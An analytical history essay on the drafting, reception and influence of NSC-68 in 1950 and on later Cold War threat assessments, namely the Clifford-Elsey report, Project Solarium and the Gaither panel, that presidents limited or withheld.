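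Nitze classified the draft as top secret and marked parts of it as restricted atomic data. He admitted in 1953 that only about one percent of it needed protection. According to the Nitze biography, he used the classification to limit who saw the draft, and above all to keep it from Johnson. Meanwhile he worked with representatives of the individual services so that they would already support the paper when Johnson learned what was in it.

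Acheson, who had become secretary of state in 1949, and Johnson met the group on 22 March in the Policy Planning Staff's conference room. In a memorandum earlier that day, Nitze had advised Acheson to begin by stressing that the White House had asked for the study, after which Nitze and Landon would present it together. Johnson said that he had heard of the draft only that morning and that neither he nor General Omar Bradley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had read it. When Nitze began to summarise the conclusions, Johnson interrupted to say that he didn't want to hear them. He accused Acheson and the group of undermining his authority, and walked out within fifteen minutes.

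Johnson then left for a meeting of NATO defence ministers in The Hague, as Acheson had known he would. While he was away, the paper circulated in the Pentagon. When he came back, it was on his desk with the approval of the Joint Chiefs and all three service secretaries. He signed it, and it went to the White House on 7 April. The official copy is dated 14 April.

On 26 March 1950 James Webb, the under secretary of state, interrupted Truman's holiday in Key West to show him a draft of NSC-68. Fordham reports that at the same meeting Webb asked Truman to move Pace out of the Bureau of the Budget and suggested that he would make a good secretary of the army. Truman agreed. On 30 March, after Truman had seen the paper, Webb sent the drafts to the State Department's senior specialists for comment.

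### What the paper argued

The finished text of *NSC-68*, written by Nitze's group, began with a conflict of ideas. It described the Soviet Union as a slave state whose rulers could not tolerate freedom anywhere because its existence threatened them. With power divided between two great states, it argued, "a defeat of free institutions anywhere is a defeat everywhere". Its example was the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in 1948, which had added little to Soviet strength because the country's resources were already at Moscow's disposal. *NSC-68* considered the loss serious because it damaged confidence in free institutions. Kennan's X Article had ranked no region above another, and *NSC-68* gave a reason for not ranking them.

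NSC-68 compared four courses of action. The United States could continue its current policies, withdraw to the Western Hemisphere, go to war, or build up the strength of the non-communist world faster than planned. It argued that continuing as before would lead to isolation anyway, because allies who doubted American protection would drift towards neutrality. Isolation would let the Soviet Union dominate Europe and Asia and leave the United States to fight alone later. It also argued that a surprise attack would not force the Soviet Union to surrender and would be "morally corrosive" for Americans.

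That left the build-up. The military argument for it was that the United States had atomic bombs but few troops ready to fight, so a limited attack by the Soviet Union or one of its allies would force Washington to choose between total war and a protest. By about 1954, the Soviet Union would also have enough atomic weapons to do enormous damage to the United States, which would make an American atomic threat less believable. Nitze later complained that people had misread this date as a forecast of war. NSC-68 called it the point at which a "disastrous situation" might arise if nothing changed, and the drafters hoped a build-up would push the date back.

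The programme had eleven parts, including higher military spending, more military aid to allies, some more economic aid, civil defence, covert operations to encourage revolt in some Soviet-controlled countries, higher taxes and cuts to other federal spending. NSC-68 stated that budgetary considerations would "need to be subordinated" because the independence of the United States might be at stake.

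NSC-68 also states more limits than its reputation suggests, but it later loosens most of them, sometimes within a few paragraphs.

| Limit in NSC-68 | What loosens it elsewhere in the text |
|---|---|
| American aims in a war do not include unconditional surrender or the subjugation of the Russian people | The drafters never describe the terms on which a war should end |
| Change in the Soviet system should come as far as possible from internal forces | Covert action should foment revolt in selected satellite countries |
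| Coexistence on tolerable terms is an immediate objective | There will be no lasting relief until the nature of the Soviet system changes |
| The United States will not start a preventive war | It should strike as soon as it is attacked and, if possible, before the Soviet blow lands |
| Force is a last resort | Any measures, "violent or non-violent", are acceptable if they serve the purpose and are not excessive |

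NSC-68, drafted by Nitze's group, held that the country could use any methods without endangering its integrity, provided it chose them carefully and did not turn the Russian people against it. This differed sharply from the Long Telegram, in which Kennan had called becoming like the adversary the greatest danger.

In August 1950 the Joint Chiefs of Staff told the secretary of defense that neither NSC 20/4 nor NSC-68 had given them clear objectives for a global war. Nitze's staff drafted another paper, NSC-79, which set out three possible aims: American dominance, world government or a balance of power. Acheson stopped the work because he thought it would leak and do great harm.

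None of these limits concerned the size of the build-up. They restricted when the United States should fight and what it should fight for, so an official could accept all of them and still support a budget of $20 billion or $60 billion. The nearest thing to a ceiling was a passage that Nitze's group carried over from NSC 20/4. It warned against permanently impairing the economy and listed "inadequate or excessive armament" among the things that could weaken the country, but NSC-68 did not explain how to tell when armament was excessive.

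### The missing price and the plan for publicity

NSC-68 deliberately contained no cost estimate. At a seminar in 1953, Nitze said the group had thought the country needed to spend about $50 billion a year on security for several years. If they had included that figure, he said, "we never would have gotten the concurrences". In 1993 he gave his estimate as about $40 billion a year and explained that Acheson had ordered the figures left out so that the government could settle the policy before arguing about how to carry it out.

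Both explanations could be true, and Acheson may well have given his order because he expected trouble over the cost figure. Nitze's earlier explanation is the more convincing account of motive, because he gave it closer to the events and it is less flattering to him. The service chiefs, the service secretaries and Johnson approved the recommendation without seeing its cost, although Nitze insisted that the drafters never hid their belief that it would be expensive.

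Nitze's recollections of the intended audience also changed. In 1953 he said that the aim was to start a political campaign for higher defence spending, and according to the biography he hoped Truman would declassify the paper for that purpose. In 1993 he rejected Acheson's view that the paper was partly meant to persuade, and maintained that the drafters wrote for the president and a few senior officials. Acheson wrote more frankly in his memoirs that the purpose had been to "bludgeon the mass mind of 'top government'" so that Truman could both make a decision and have it carried out.

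The group's minutes support the account Nitze gave in 1953. On 10 March two consultants, Chester Barnard of the Rockefeller Foundation and the physicist Henry Smyth, discussed how to win over the public. According to the State Department's record, Barnard thought the government would struggle to do this alone, because the people who knew the facts couldn't talk about them. He proposed that the president appoint five or ten respected citizens, let them see the secret material and leave them free to publish their own conclusions. They could then tell Americans, "you can accept what we say". He suggested General Eisenhower, then president of Columbia University, and a "sane, prominent churchman".

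Smyth said the only thing missing from the draft was "a gospel which lends itself to preaching". Nitze answered that a presidential speech might be a better place for it. Drew's introduction to the 1994 collection attributes the gospel phrase to Nitze, but the minutes attribute it to Smyth. A week later the group discussed having outsiders rewrite the argument for ordinary readers in "Hemingway sentences". Robert Lovett, a former under secretary of state, wanted "a much vaster propaganda machine" that would enlist schools, colleges and churches.

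In the same record, Nitze expressed doubts that he left out of the public case. He conceded that the draft tended to overestimate Russian strength and underestimate Russian weaknesses, and said the group was rewriting one chapter for that reason. He remarked that an arms build-up on both sides was "not necessarily a deterrent to war" and might create a garrison state in which Americans lost most of their freedoms. He concluded that the country had to arm and seek agreement at the same time. The finished NSC-68 states that, for some time, any offer to negotiate a general settlement could be "only a tactic".

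### Objections inside the government

The strongest criticism from within the State Department came from Llewellyn Thompson, the deputy assistant secretary for European affairs and a specialist on the Soviet Union. In his memorandum to Acheson, Thompson agreed with most of the analysis but wrote that the conclusions "do not appear to flow logically" from it. The draft recommended sharp increases in military spending and military aid without describing what the government was already spending or planned to spend. Without a survey of current programmes, nobody could tell how far they fell short. Thompson suspected that a proper survey would show the country needed "no very great increase" but a better use of what it had. He wanted a board including Acheson, Johnson, Bradley and the chairmen of the two congressional armed services committees to examine the conclusions before anyone adopted them.

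This objection deserved an answer but did not get one before the paper reached Truman. Thompson had described a "sharp" increase in military spending and the final version calls for a "substantial" one, but the difference may only reflect his paraphrase. The final version still has no survey of existing programmes.

Raymond Hare, acting head of the department's Near Eastern, South Asian and African bureau, wrote in a memorandum that he found the facts "alarmingly convincing". But he wondered whether the analytical approach might overlook less tangible considerations that should temper the conclusions.

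Charles Bohlen, who knew the Soviet Union as well as anyone in the department, objected to NSC-68's account of Soviet motives. He thought that Soviet leaders cared most about keeping power at home, then about controlling their satellites, and only then about spreading communism. Kennan agreed with him. Nitze changed some of the wording but admitted that he "was never able to satisfy them". The disagreement mattered for policy because a government that puts its own survival first is likely to be cautious, which weakens the case for rearming quickly. Bohlen did not oppose rearmament itself. In *The Bases of Soviet Action*, a memorandum he wrote for a later review of NSC-68, he called any estimate of Soviet intentions highly speculative but thought that the undisputed features of the Soviet system justified the Western programmes. He would have based the case for the build-up on Soviet capabilities,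 without claiming to know Soviet intentions.

Willard Thorp, the assistant secretary for economic affairs, disputed the claim that the Soviet economy was closing the gap with the American one. He thought the gap was widening in America's favour, and the paper's figures give him some support. NSC-68 put American output in 1949 at $255 billion, with 6 percent going to the military, and the resources available to the Soviet Union at about $65 billion, with 14 percent going to the military. Military spending was therefore roughly $15 billion against $9 billion. American investment was also about twice the Soviet figure. NSC-68 already argued that Soviet soldiers and factories were far cheaper, so a dollar bought Moscow much more fighting power. This is a fair point about armies, but it doesn't show that the Soviet economy was catching up.

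The last critic was William Schaub, a middle-ranking official whom the Bureau of the Budget sent to the committee that worked on NSC-68 after April. He objected vigorously to the spending it implied and thought its contrast between slavery and freedom misdescribed the choice as people in much of the world saw it. Fordham finds no sign that his comments had any effect, and most of the others on the committee outranked him.

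These objections arrived late, came from people with little power, or both. The critics also disagreed with different parts of the argument, and no one was responsible for combining their points. A board like the one Thompson proposed might have done that.

### Did Truman accept the build-up before Korea?

On 12 April Truman referred NSC-68 to the National Security Council and asked what programmes it involved and what they would cost. He approved its conclusions on 30 September, three months after North Korea invaded the South. Most historians conclude that the cost request stalled the paper and the war led to its approval. Wells wrote that without the war the administration would not have approved a major increase in defence spending, and Leffler also thinks Truman would not have allowed an increase. Robert Pollard calls the war the "true watershed". The Council on Foreign Relations' *TWE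 Remembers NSC 68* quotes Acheson's later remark that "Korea saved us".

Fordham disagrees and has a fair amount of evidence. Acheson wrote in his memoirs that NSC-68 became national policy after the council discussed it in April, so both sides can quote him. After the same meeting Johnson told Pentagon officials privately that his economy programme was dead and that he had shaken hands with the president on it. Charles Murphy, a White House lawyer so impressed by the paper that he stayed at home for a day to study it, was preparing a presidential speech based on it for early June. On 8 June Truman welcomed a proposal that Averell Harriman move to the White House, partly to coordinate the "implementation" of NSC-68. Harriman started on 16 June, nine days before the invasion.

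Truman's referral of the paper to the National Security Council doesn't look like an attempt to bury it. Murphy, who had been persuaded by the paper, recalled advising Truman to send it there and to bring in Leon Keyserling, the acting chairman of the Council of Economic Advisers. Keyserling believed that the economy could support much more spending. According to Murphy, when the committee asked how much the country could afford, Keyserling always answered, "I don't know, but you haven't reached it yet." Truman had asked for the estimates quickly, and the White House later brought the deadline forward.

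Fordham argues that the change came about because Truman was listening to different people. In September 1949 four important officials, Nourse, Kennan, Pace and Johnson, favoured small budgets. Nourse resigned in November after losing patience with Keyserling, who took his place. Kennan thought two or three Marine divisions would be enough for the military side of containment, and in January Acheson replaced him with Nitze. Pace went to the Army at the end of March, and his successor kept out of the argument. Johnson kept his job until September 1950 but had lost most of his influence. By April, rejecting NSC-68 would have meant overruling almost every senior adviser on foreign and economic policy. Fordham adds that it would have risked the support of the internationally minded bankers and businessmen the Democratic party relied on.

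The dates support Fordham on the order of events, but less clearly on the causes. Nourse and Kennan had left their posts before Truman ordered the study, so nobody removed them to get NSC-68 approved. Fordham accepts that the advocates did not arrange all the changes and calls the evidence linking Pace's transfer to the paper circumstantial. Truman himself agreed to the transfer on the day Webb showed him the paper, and he made Keyserling's appointment permanent in May. He may have changed his advisers because his own views were shifting. Fordham also argues that Truman dropped national health insurance and other domestic bills from his priorities in May to make room for rearmament. That argument rests on a comparison of two lists written by a White House aide. It is plausible, but the bills had made little progress in Congress anyway.

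The budget evidence supports Fordham least on the size of the programme, which is the most important question. On 23 May Truman told budget officials to keep asking questions about the NSC-68 programmes and said that the increase was "definitely not as large as some of the people seemed to think". He evidently expected some increase, but he doesn't seem to have expected military spending to triple.

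The National Security Resources Board's *Comments on NSC/68 Programs*, from the end of that month, shows the same thing. It includes a table of costs up to 1957. The board, which planned for economic mobilisation, proposed spending over $14 billion on civil defence alone. The table lists $13.7 billion for the Defense Department in fiscal 1950 but leaves every later year blank. Seven weeks after NSC-68 reached the White House, the officials responsible for estimating its cost had no figure for future defence spending, its largest item.

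The board reported that agencies also disagreed about whether a Soviet attack was possible by 1954 or at any other date. The board thought the government had to settle this before it could turn NSC-68 into programmes.

Congress was a further obstacle because most members wanted more cuts. The administration brought in John Foster Dulles, a prominent Republican, as a consultant. It also tried to set up regular talks with five Republican senators, but this plan collapsed when the Democratic chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee objected to being bypassed. Many conservative Republicans declined invitations to the State Department's informal evenings. Fordham says nobody can know whether rearmament would have passed without the war, though he is confident that the administration meant to try.

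The historical tables of the Office of Management and Budget show how national defence outlays changed next. Fiscal 1950 ended on 30 June, five days after North Korea invaded South Korea.

| Fiscal year | National defence outlays, billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| 1950 | 13.7 |
| 1951 | 23.6 |
| 1952 | 46.1 |
| 1953 | 52.8 |

Spending almost quadrupled in three years and ended close to the figure that Nitze had kept out of the paper. Approved budgets rose faster than spending because weapons take years to build and pay for. Drew puts the fiscal 1951 budget at $48.2 billion and the Council on Foreign Relations puts it at $58 billion, presumably because they count different things.

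Military spending rose in stages. In the summer of 1950 Truman asked Congress for another $10 billion for the armed forces and $4 billion in military aid, most of it for NATO countries. On 22 August senior officials were still discussing what "utmost urgency" meant for the size and timing of the build-up. On 30 September Truman approved the conclusions of NSC-68 but put off a decision on the programmes and their costs. In November a large Chinese force drove the American and allied armies back in Korea. The Joint Chiefs and the new secretary of defense, George Marshall, decided to bring the whole programme forward by two years. In December Truman asked for another $16.8 billion, approved the programmes, and declared a national emergency.

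Both sides in this dispute are probably partly right. By the end of April, Truman seems to have given up on further cuts and been ready to ask for more money. An increase of several billion dollars would fit everything he did that spring. Nothing before 25 June suggests spending of $40 billion or $50 billion, and the move to that level followed the North Korean attack and then the Chinese one.

NSC-68 probably had more influence over what the money bought. A government that cared only about Korea would have had little reason to send most of the new military aid to Europe or station more troops there, as Nitze's group had wanted. Nor would spending have stayed high after the fighting ended. Fordham noted in 1997 that American military spending, adjusted for inflation, had never returned to its pre-1950 level.

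### The case that the paper was right

Nitze defended NSC-68 for the rest of his life, mostly by arguing for the means it proposed. He pointed out that the paper reaffirmed the objectives of NSC 20/4, which he credited to Kennan, and reproduced much of its text. The United States had already promised to protect western Europe but had let its forces shrink, relying on its monopoly of atomic weapons to cover the difference. That monopoly was now gone. Nitze argued that once the Soviet Union could answer an atomic attack in kind, the threat to start one would gradually lose its value, and NATO would need enough conventional troops to hold back an invasion. He thought negotiating before NATO had them would be pointless because any agreement would reflect Western weakness.

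NSC-68 noted that personal consumption in the United States had risen by about a fifth between 1939 and 1944, while the government was fighting a world war. Nitze and Keyserling agreed in 1950 that the country could afford $40 billion a year if it raised taxes and controlled scarce materials. Nitze blamed the inflation that followed on the administration's decision to borrow instead.

Defenders of NSC-68 can also cite Korea. The paper stated in April that the United States lacked the forces to meet a local attack with local action, and in June North Korea, a Soviet ally, made such an attack. Nitze at first opposed sending troops because he thought "we did not have the assets to do it". Strategic warnings are rarely tested so quickly. Edwards and Spalding, in a sympathetic history, call NSC-68 the most important national security document of the Cold War and present it as a response to a united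 and expansionist communism.

NSC-68's argument about military forces has held up better than its argument about Soviet aims. North Korea's invasion of South Korea in June 1950 showed that an ally of Moscow would attack where it expected little resistance. Bohlen and Kennan could have accepted that without believing in a Soviet design for world domination. Some of the figures behind the paper were also wrong. Nitze acknowledged in 1993 that the CIA had credited the Soviet army with about 175 combat-ready divisions, when only a third were at full strength, another third were at half strength and the rest were skeleton units. A smaller Soviet army would still have outnumbered NATO's, but the estimate affected how many forces the West seemed to need and how soon.

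Nitze told an audience in 1993 that the drafters had seen an ideological contest in which the Soviet side could not compromise, and that "others thought this judgment was wrong". He left it to historians to sort out the evidence.

### A warning whose author wanted the build-up

People often cite NSC-68 as a warning that militarised American policy, and it did help to do so. But its author, Paul Nitze, wanted that result, so the warning was not captured. He diagnosed a military weakness, recommended a large build-up and got one. Where officials departed from his advice, they mostly did less than he wanted or paid for the build-up in a way he disliked. They also kept to the most important limit and did not start a preventive war against the Soviet Union.

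If a warning was captured, it was Kennan's earlier one, which Nitze's group took over. They kept his picture of a hostile Soviet Union that would retreat before firm resistance, and his hope that its system would change from within. They also repeated the aims that his staff had written into NSC 20/4. But they added a military programme on a scale that Kennan had not proposed, and in January 1950 he had set out a very different view of atomic weapons in a long memorandum. Nitze replied that NSC 20/4 already called for "timely and adequate preparation", and that he had merely worked out what was adequate after the Soviet test. He had a point, since the phrase sets no upper limit on preparation, and Forrestal had used the same paper within a week of its approval.

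Nitze did not feel his advice had prevailed. In one of his last papers for the Truman administration, he complained that security programmes had "never actually been consistent" with the government's stated objectives. Defense Department officials had told him, to his dismay, that nobody had designed their budget to achieve the position of strength those objectives required. On 12 January 1953, with military spending at almost four times its level before the Korean War, he sent Acheson a gloomy memorandum about the weaknesses that remained. Eisenhower, who intended to spend less, took office eight days later.

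## Alarming reports that presidents held back, 1946 to 1961

More than three years before NSC-68 reached him, Truman read a secret paper that urged readiness for atomic war with the Soviet Union, and he kept it to himself. Eisenhower heard the case for a more aggressive policy in 1953 and for a large build-up in 1957, and accepted only parts of each. These papers described a Soviet threat about as grave as the one in NSC-68, but no war broke out to strengthen their case as the Korean War had strengthened NSC-68's, so some of what looks like presidential restraint may have been luck.

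### The Clifford-Elsey report

In July 1946 Truman asked his special counsel, Clark Clifford, for an account of Soviet conduct. Clifford and his assistant, George Elsey, collected material from across the government. In *Letter to Fleet Admiral William D. Leahy from Clark M. Clifford* (1946), Clifford told the president's chief of staff that Truman wanted estimates from the Central Intelligence Group, the forerunner of the CIA. Some of the collected material survives in Clifford's files, according to the Truman Library's guide, *Clifford, Clark M. Papers*. The finished report, "American Relations With the Soviet Union", went to Truman on 24 September.

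Clifford and Elsey took their account of Soviet motives largely from the Long Telegram. Like Kennan, they described leaders who thought conflict with capitalism inevitable but would respect strength. They then drew a military conclusion that Kennan had left out, that the United States must be prepared to wage atomic and biological war and needed a mobile army backed by strong naval and air forces. Kennan saw a draft and approved of its general tone, so it is hard to call this capture, but it shows how quickly an official could get from the telegram's analysis to a weapons programme.

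Clifford recalled in his 1991 memoirs that Truman telephoned him early the next morning, asked how many copies existed and told him to bring in all of them. By his account, Truman thought the report valuable but feared that a leak would wreck what remained of relations with Moscow. A recollection after 45 years is weak evidence for a private conversation, but it is consistent with the report staying out of public view until 1968, when Arthur Krock, the columnist who had drawn attention to the X Article, printed it in his memoirs.

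The timing probably mattered too. On 20 September Truman had dismissed his commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, who had publicly criticised the firmer line towards the Soviet Union. Four days later, a leaked White House paper about atomic and biological war would have given Wallace an argument against that policy.

Forrestal had spread the Long Telegram around Washington that spring, but Truman let almost nobody use the Clifford-Elsey report, which was based on the same diagnosis. The difference in circulation affected policy less than one might expect. No military build-up followed either document, and within six months Truman was asking Congress for aid to Greece and Turkey in language as sweeping as anything his aides had written. Withholding the report let him control when the public would hear the warning and kept the report's military advice out of the budget debate.

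### Project Solarium

Eisenhower had campaigned in 1952 alongside Republicans who condemned containment as too passive and promised to free the countries under Soviet control. Once in office, he had to decide whether to pursue that goal. A conversation in the White House solarium in the spring of 1953 led him to set up three task forces, each of which would develop and argue for a different policy. According to *Solarium at 70*, a National Defense University study, they worked in the basement of the National War College for six weeks that summer.

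Eisenhower received a recommendation that Kennan, who had recently retired from the Foreign Service, lead Task Force A, which was assigned containment. Task Force B worked on drawing a line around the Soviet bloc and warning Moscow that any advance across it would mean general war. Task Force C had to make the case for rolling back Soviet power.

The teams disagreed most about whether time favoured the United States. Kennan's team thought it did politically and economically, but not with regard to the growing Soviet stock of nuclear weapons. Task Force C, the alarmed team in 1953, favoured confrontation because it assumed that the country was losing ground and had to reduce Soviet power everywhere. According to *Project Solarium III*, a blog history of the exercise by johnw, the team proposed to do this mainly through subversion and covert action, with military force in a lesser role.

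On 16 July all three teams presented their cases to Eisenhower. *Minutes of the 155th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1953), published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, lists the secretaries of state, defense and the treasury and the director of the Bureau of the Budget in the audience. Nitze's group had worked without the budget bureau when drafting in 1950, but this time the officials who would have to find the money heard the proposals at the same time as the president.

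Eisenhower closed the session with a summary that Kennan later praised. He remarked that the only thing worse than losing a global war would be winning one, and he wanted the best parts of the three cases combined. Lay (1953), in *Memorandum to the National Security Council by the Executive Secretary*, then sent the members written summaries for their next discussion. The council's staff had prepared them, and task force representatives had agreed to the wording. This small step addressed a problem with Kennan's telegram, whose readers had passed on its diagnosis without its limits. The Solarium task forces could at least object if a summary left out something they cared about.

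The National Security Council (1953) adopted the resulting policy, NSC 162/2, on 29 October. The policy kept containment and the alliances that went with it. It also kept covert measures to make trouble for Moscow inside its own bloc, a modest part of what Task Force C had wanted. It rejected the larger aim on the grounds that the United States could not detach any major Soviet satellite except by war or with Soviet consent. NSC 162/2 stated that the country must meet the Soviet threat without seriously weakening its own economy. To do both, it relied on the ability to inflict "massive retaliatory damage" and on the principle that nuclear weapons would be as available for use in a war as other munitions.

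NSC 162/2 also dropped NSC-68's emphasis on 1954 as the year when the danger would become acute. Eisenhower wanted a level of effort the country could keep up for decades, and he saw little sense in tying spending to a peak year that planners might keep moving.

It is not clear how much the exercise changed Eisenhower's mind. He was already sceptical of rollback and determined to cut spending, and he may have wanted the contest partly so that his more combative colleagues would see their preferred policy lose a fair hearing. That would still have been useful, because the advocates of rollback had six weeks, a staff and an hour with the president, and could hardly complain that nobody had listened. But all three teams assumed that the Soviet Union was hostile and expanding. They proposed different responses to the threat, and no team was asked to argue that it was smaller than it looked.

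### What the Gaither panel proposed

In April 1957 the National Security Council asked for a study of ways to protect civilians in a nuclear attack. The Gaither panel, named after its first chairman, H. Rowan Gaither of the Ford Foundation, took on the study. When Gaither fell ill in September, Robert Sprague, an electronics manufacturer, took over as director. More than ninety people took part. The roster lists Nitze among the project members, and the advisory panel included Robert Lovett, who had asked for a bigger propaganda effort when Nitze's group consulted him in 1950.

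Congress's Joint Committee on Defense Production printed the panel's text in 1976 as *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age*. The panel went beyond its assignment, much as Nitze's group had. Its members concluded that the best way to protect civilians was to prevent war, so they gave priority to the Strategic Air Command, the bomber force that would carry out any nuclear retaliation. They thought a surprise attack during a period of low tension could destroy most of the bombers on the ground. They estimated that by 1959 the Soviet Union might have intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) that would leave the force almost completely vulnerable. They considered the next two years critical and warned that the risk would be "unacceptable" if the government failed to act at once.

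The panel had replaced 1954 with a new year of danger. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957, which made the new date easier to believe when Sprague and his colleagues delivered the report a month later.

The panel priced and ranked its proposals, which Nitze's group had avoided doing in 1950. The measures of highest value would cost $19 billion over five years and included keeping about 500 bombers ready to take off on warning, shelters for the aircraft, and far more missiles. Measures of "somewhat lower than highest value" would cost another $25 billion and included better air defence, a defence against missiles and a nationwide system of fallout shelters, which protect people from radiation but not from blast. The defence budget was then about $38 billion a year, and the whole programme would have added almost $12 billion in 1961, its most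 expensive year. The panel considered this affordable because defence spending would still take a smaller share of national output than the 14 percent it took during the Korean War, but admitted that taxes would have to rise.

The panel conceded in a footnote that none of the numbers in its list of Soviet weapons "can be precisely known", though it maintained that the general scale was well established. The members also complained that the government had too few solid facts about Soviet capabilities. Their timetable ended with a race after 1970 that neither side could win, and they concluded that it was very important to keep trying to reach a dependable agreement on limiting arms. The committee staff who introduced the 1976 edition wrote that the panel had entirely neglected arms control. That is unfair, because the report refers to it twice, but both references are brief and easy to miss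 among pages of proposed missiles.

### Eisenhower's answer

Eisenhower first responded on 4 November, when Gaither and several colleagues briefed him privately. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (1957) shows that he disagreed politely but thoroughly. He thought the strategic forces were stronger than the panel had suggested, because American bases overseas let the bombers disperse and threaten the Soviet Union from many directions. He expected aircraft to remain the main means of attack for five years and thought the real danger would come after that. He said that if an enemy could kill half the population, the only defence was to retaliate, and he did not see how the nation could survive such losses as an organised society.

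He also objected to the kind of effort the panel wanted. Americans would carry a heavy load for a couple of years, he said, but it was very hard to get them to accept burdens without an end date. Democracies seemed able to act only in a crisis, and "we do not think government by crisis is the right process", he said. Somebody had recently advised him to call for a spurt of activity without mentioning that the problem might last forty years. He thought that would be inaccurate, because the country would have to carry the load until the Soviet Union changed internally.

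The full council heard the panel on 7 November. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 343d Meeting of the National Security Council* (1957) records that Secretary of State John Foster Dulles made the broadest objection. He said the Soviet Union had made its greatest gains between 1945 and 1950, when the United States was at its strongest, so military power alone could not decide the contest. He warned that a government that spent everything on arms and shelters might have nothing left for the political and economic struggle already under way. Dulles also thought that if Americans built shelters and the Europeans could not, the United States could "write off" its European allies. Eisenhower said that men in the Kremlin would probably adopt the whole programme, whatever it did to their people, but that he could not.

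Eisenhower took one part of the warning very seriously. After the meeting, Sprague told a small group in the president's office how few bombers could have left the ground in time on a recent day. Two months later, Eisenhower said that the readiness of the bombers and the country's retaliatory power interested him more than anything else in the report.

The council divided the proposals among the responsible departments and asked for written comments by mid-December, without voting on the report as a whole. Treasury, the Bureau of the Budget and the Council of Economic Advisers had to comment on the costs. Truman had also asked for a cost estimate in April 1950, but only after Nitze's group had collected its signatures. By January the staff had sorted the panel's 26 recommendations by how far each department agreed. The Office of the Historian's *Briefing Note for the 350th NSC Meeting* shows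 how the plans compared.

| Measure | Gaither panel | Plans in January 1958 |
|---|---|---|
| ICBMs by mid-1963 | 600 | 130 |
| Intermediate-range missiles by the end of 1960 | 240 | 120 |
| Submarines carrying Polaris missiles | 18 | 3 in the budget, 9 under discussion |
| Bombers able to take off on warning | About 500 | 157, rising to 515 by mid-1959 |
| Nationwide fallout shelters | Yes, over about five years | Not approved |

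Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, estimated that his department's response came to perhaps half the money the panel wanted. According to the 1976 introduction, the report's only immediate effect was a slight rise in defence spending. The table suggests that the report had more effect than that, at least on the bombers, although some of the increases were under way before the panel reported. The Defense Department rejected only one recommendation outright, blast shelters at bomber bases, because they would not protect the runways.

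The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 351st Meeting of the National Security Council* records a separate debate on 16 January about public fallout shelters. Leo Hoegh, the civil defence administrator, argued that shelters would cost about $125 a person, might save 50 million lives and would convince Moscow that the United States was willing to fight. Dulles answered that a nation taking to shelters would lose its nerve for retaliation. Vice President Richard Nixon asked whether it would matter much to Soviet planners if an attack killed 40 million Americans instead of 60 million, since the country would be finished either way. Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, worried that the Russians might strike before the shelters were ready.

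Budget officials showed that existing taxes would cover the highest-value measures over five years and still leave a surplus. Adding shelters would turn that surplus into a $19 billion deficit. The council nevertheless recorded that cost was "not the determining" element in its decision. The discussion supports this, since even the budget director said money should not settle the question. The council declined to begin a national programme and asked a committee to suggest cheaper steps, such as shelters in new federal buildings.

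At the same meeting the CIA director, Allen Dulles, reported that the Soviet Union had not tested an ICBM since early September, and wondered whether it was hiding its tests. Eisenhower, "shooting from the hip", guessed that the Soviets were having trouble with the missile, because in his military experience armies tested a weapon more often as it neared completion. His guess turned out to be much closer to the truth than the panel's timetable.

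### The leak and the missile gap

At the end of the 7 November meeting, Eisenhower wondered aloud how long the matter could stay secret. On 20 December the *Washington Post* published a story by Chalmers Roberts describing the report as a warning that the country was in the gravest danger of its history and on the way to becoming a second-class power. Lovett, one of the panel's advisers, had told the council in November that he saw nothing too desperate in the situation, though he thought action was urgent.

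A supporter of the panel's views could have been responsible for any distortion of them. The panel had recommended a campaign of public education, and in the 4 November meeting two members had pressed Eisenhower to take the case to the country. Whoever spoke to Roberts brought the report to the public, as the panel had wanted.

Lyndon Johnson, the Democratic leader in the Senate, was then holding hearings on missiles and satellites. He asked for the report, and the White House refused. By 6 January his subcommittee had held ten conferences with White House staff without getting it, according to the LBJ Library's *1958 Chronology* (2025). Air Force generals meanwhile testified that the administration was building missiles more slowly than it could. On 19 January Johnson disclosed that another classified study called for more spending than the Gaither panel had proposed.

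The refusal kept little information about Soviet forces from the senators. In *Memorandum From the Director of Central Intelligence*, Dulles (1957) compared the report with his earlier secret testimony to them. He found that his testimony had been far more detailed and that the report contained almost nothing significant about Soviet forces that they had not heard. But the senators lacked the panel's comparison of the two sides and its timetable of American vulnerability.

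The minutes of the National Security Council (1958) for 6 January show officials divided over whether to publish a summary of the report. Nixon said that the published accounts were "fantastically" worse than the report, and that most of the recommendations were already in Roberts's story. He saw a danger only in releasing the timetable. Gordon Gray, the director of defence mobilisation, also wanted a summary published. Robert Cutler, the national security adviser, violently opposed releasing any written version. The full text stayed secret until January 1973. By then the *New York Times* had requested it, been refused and appealed to a review committee chaired by Eisenhower's son John, according to a press cutting in CIA files.

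Because the administration stayed silent, the public heard only one side of the argument. Newspapers had reported that a panel of eminent men predicted Soviet superiority in missiles, but Eisenhower's doubts about the timetable, the pause in Soviet testing and Dulles's point about the years after 1945 were in top secret minutes. Eisenhower also had photographs from U-2 spy planes that showed little sign of a large Soviet missile force, but he could not cite them without admitting to the flights.

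John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 partly on the "missile gap", the claim that the Soviet Union was moving far ahead in ICBMs. His administration later had to admit that the gap did not exist. When the Gaither panel reported, the Soviet Union probably had fewer than a dozen operational ICBMs.

The leak was only one source of the claim. Sputnik would have frightened people anyway, and in January 1958 the government's own intelligence estimate was that the Soviet Union might have 100 ICBMs by mid-1959, when the United States would have ten. The leak probably gave the claim more authority, because critics could now cite the president's own advisers against him. It also narrowed the warning. The panel had cared most about getting bombers off the ground in time, which the administration was already working on, but the election argument was mainly about which country had more missiles.

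Kennedy's administration won more money for strategic weapons, including many that the panel had recommended, but could not persuade Congress to pay for a large shelter programme. Eisenhower's refusal on missiles therefore lasted about three years, and his decision on shelters lasted much longer.

### How much credit each restraint deserves

Restricting copies kept Truman's report secret because only two aides had to keep quiet. The same method failed for Eisenhower, whose panel had more than ninety members and staff. Secrecy does not necessarily favour caution, because it benefits whoever decides who sees the paper. Nitze used it against Louis Johnson in 1950.

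Rival teams seem to work better, at least for choosing a response. In 1953 they gave the National Security Council three policies to compare, whereas NSC-68 had presented alternatives to make its preferred policy look better. The reviews of the Gaither report served a similar purpose, since each department had to say in writing what it would and would not do. But competition between teams can also increase alarm, as the outside review of the CIA's estimates did in 1976. Much depends on who picks the teams and what they have to argue.

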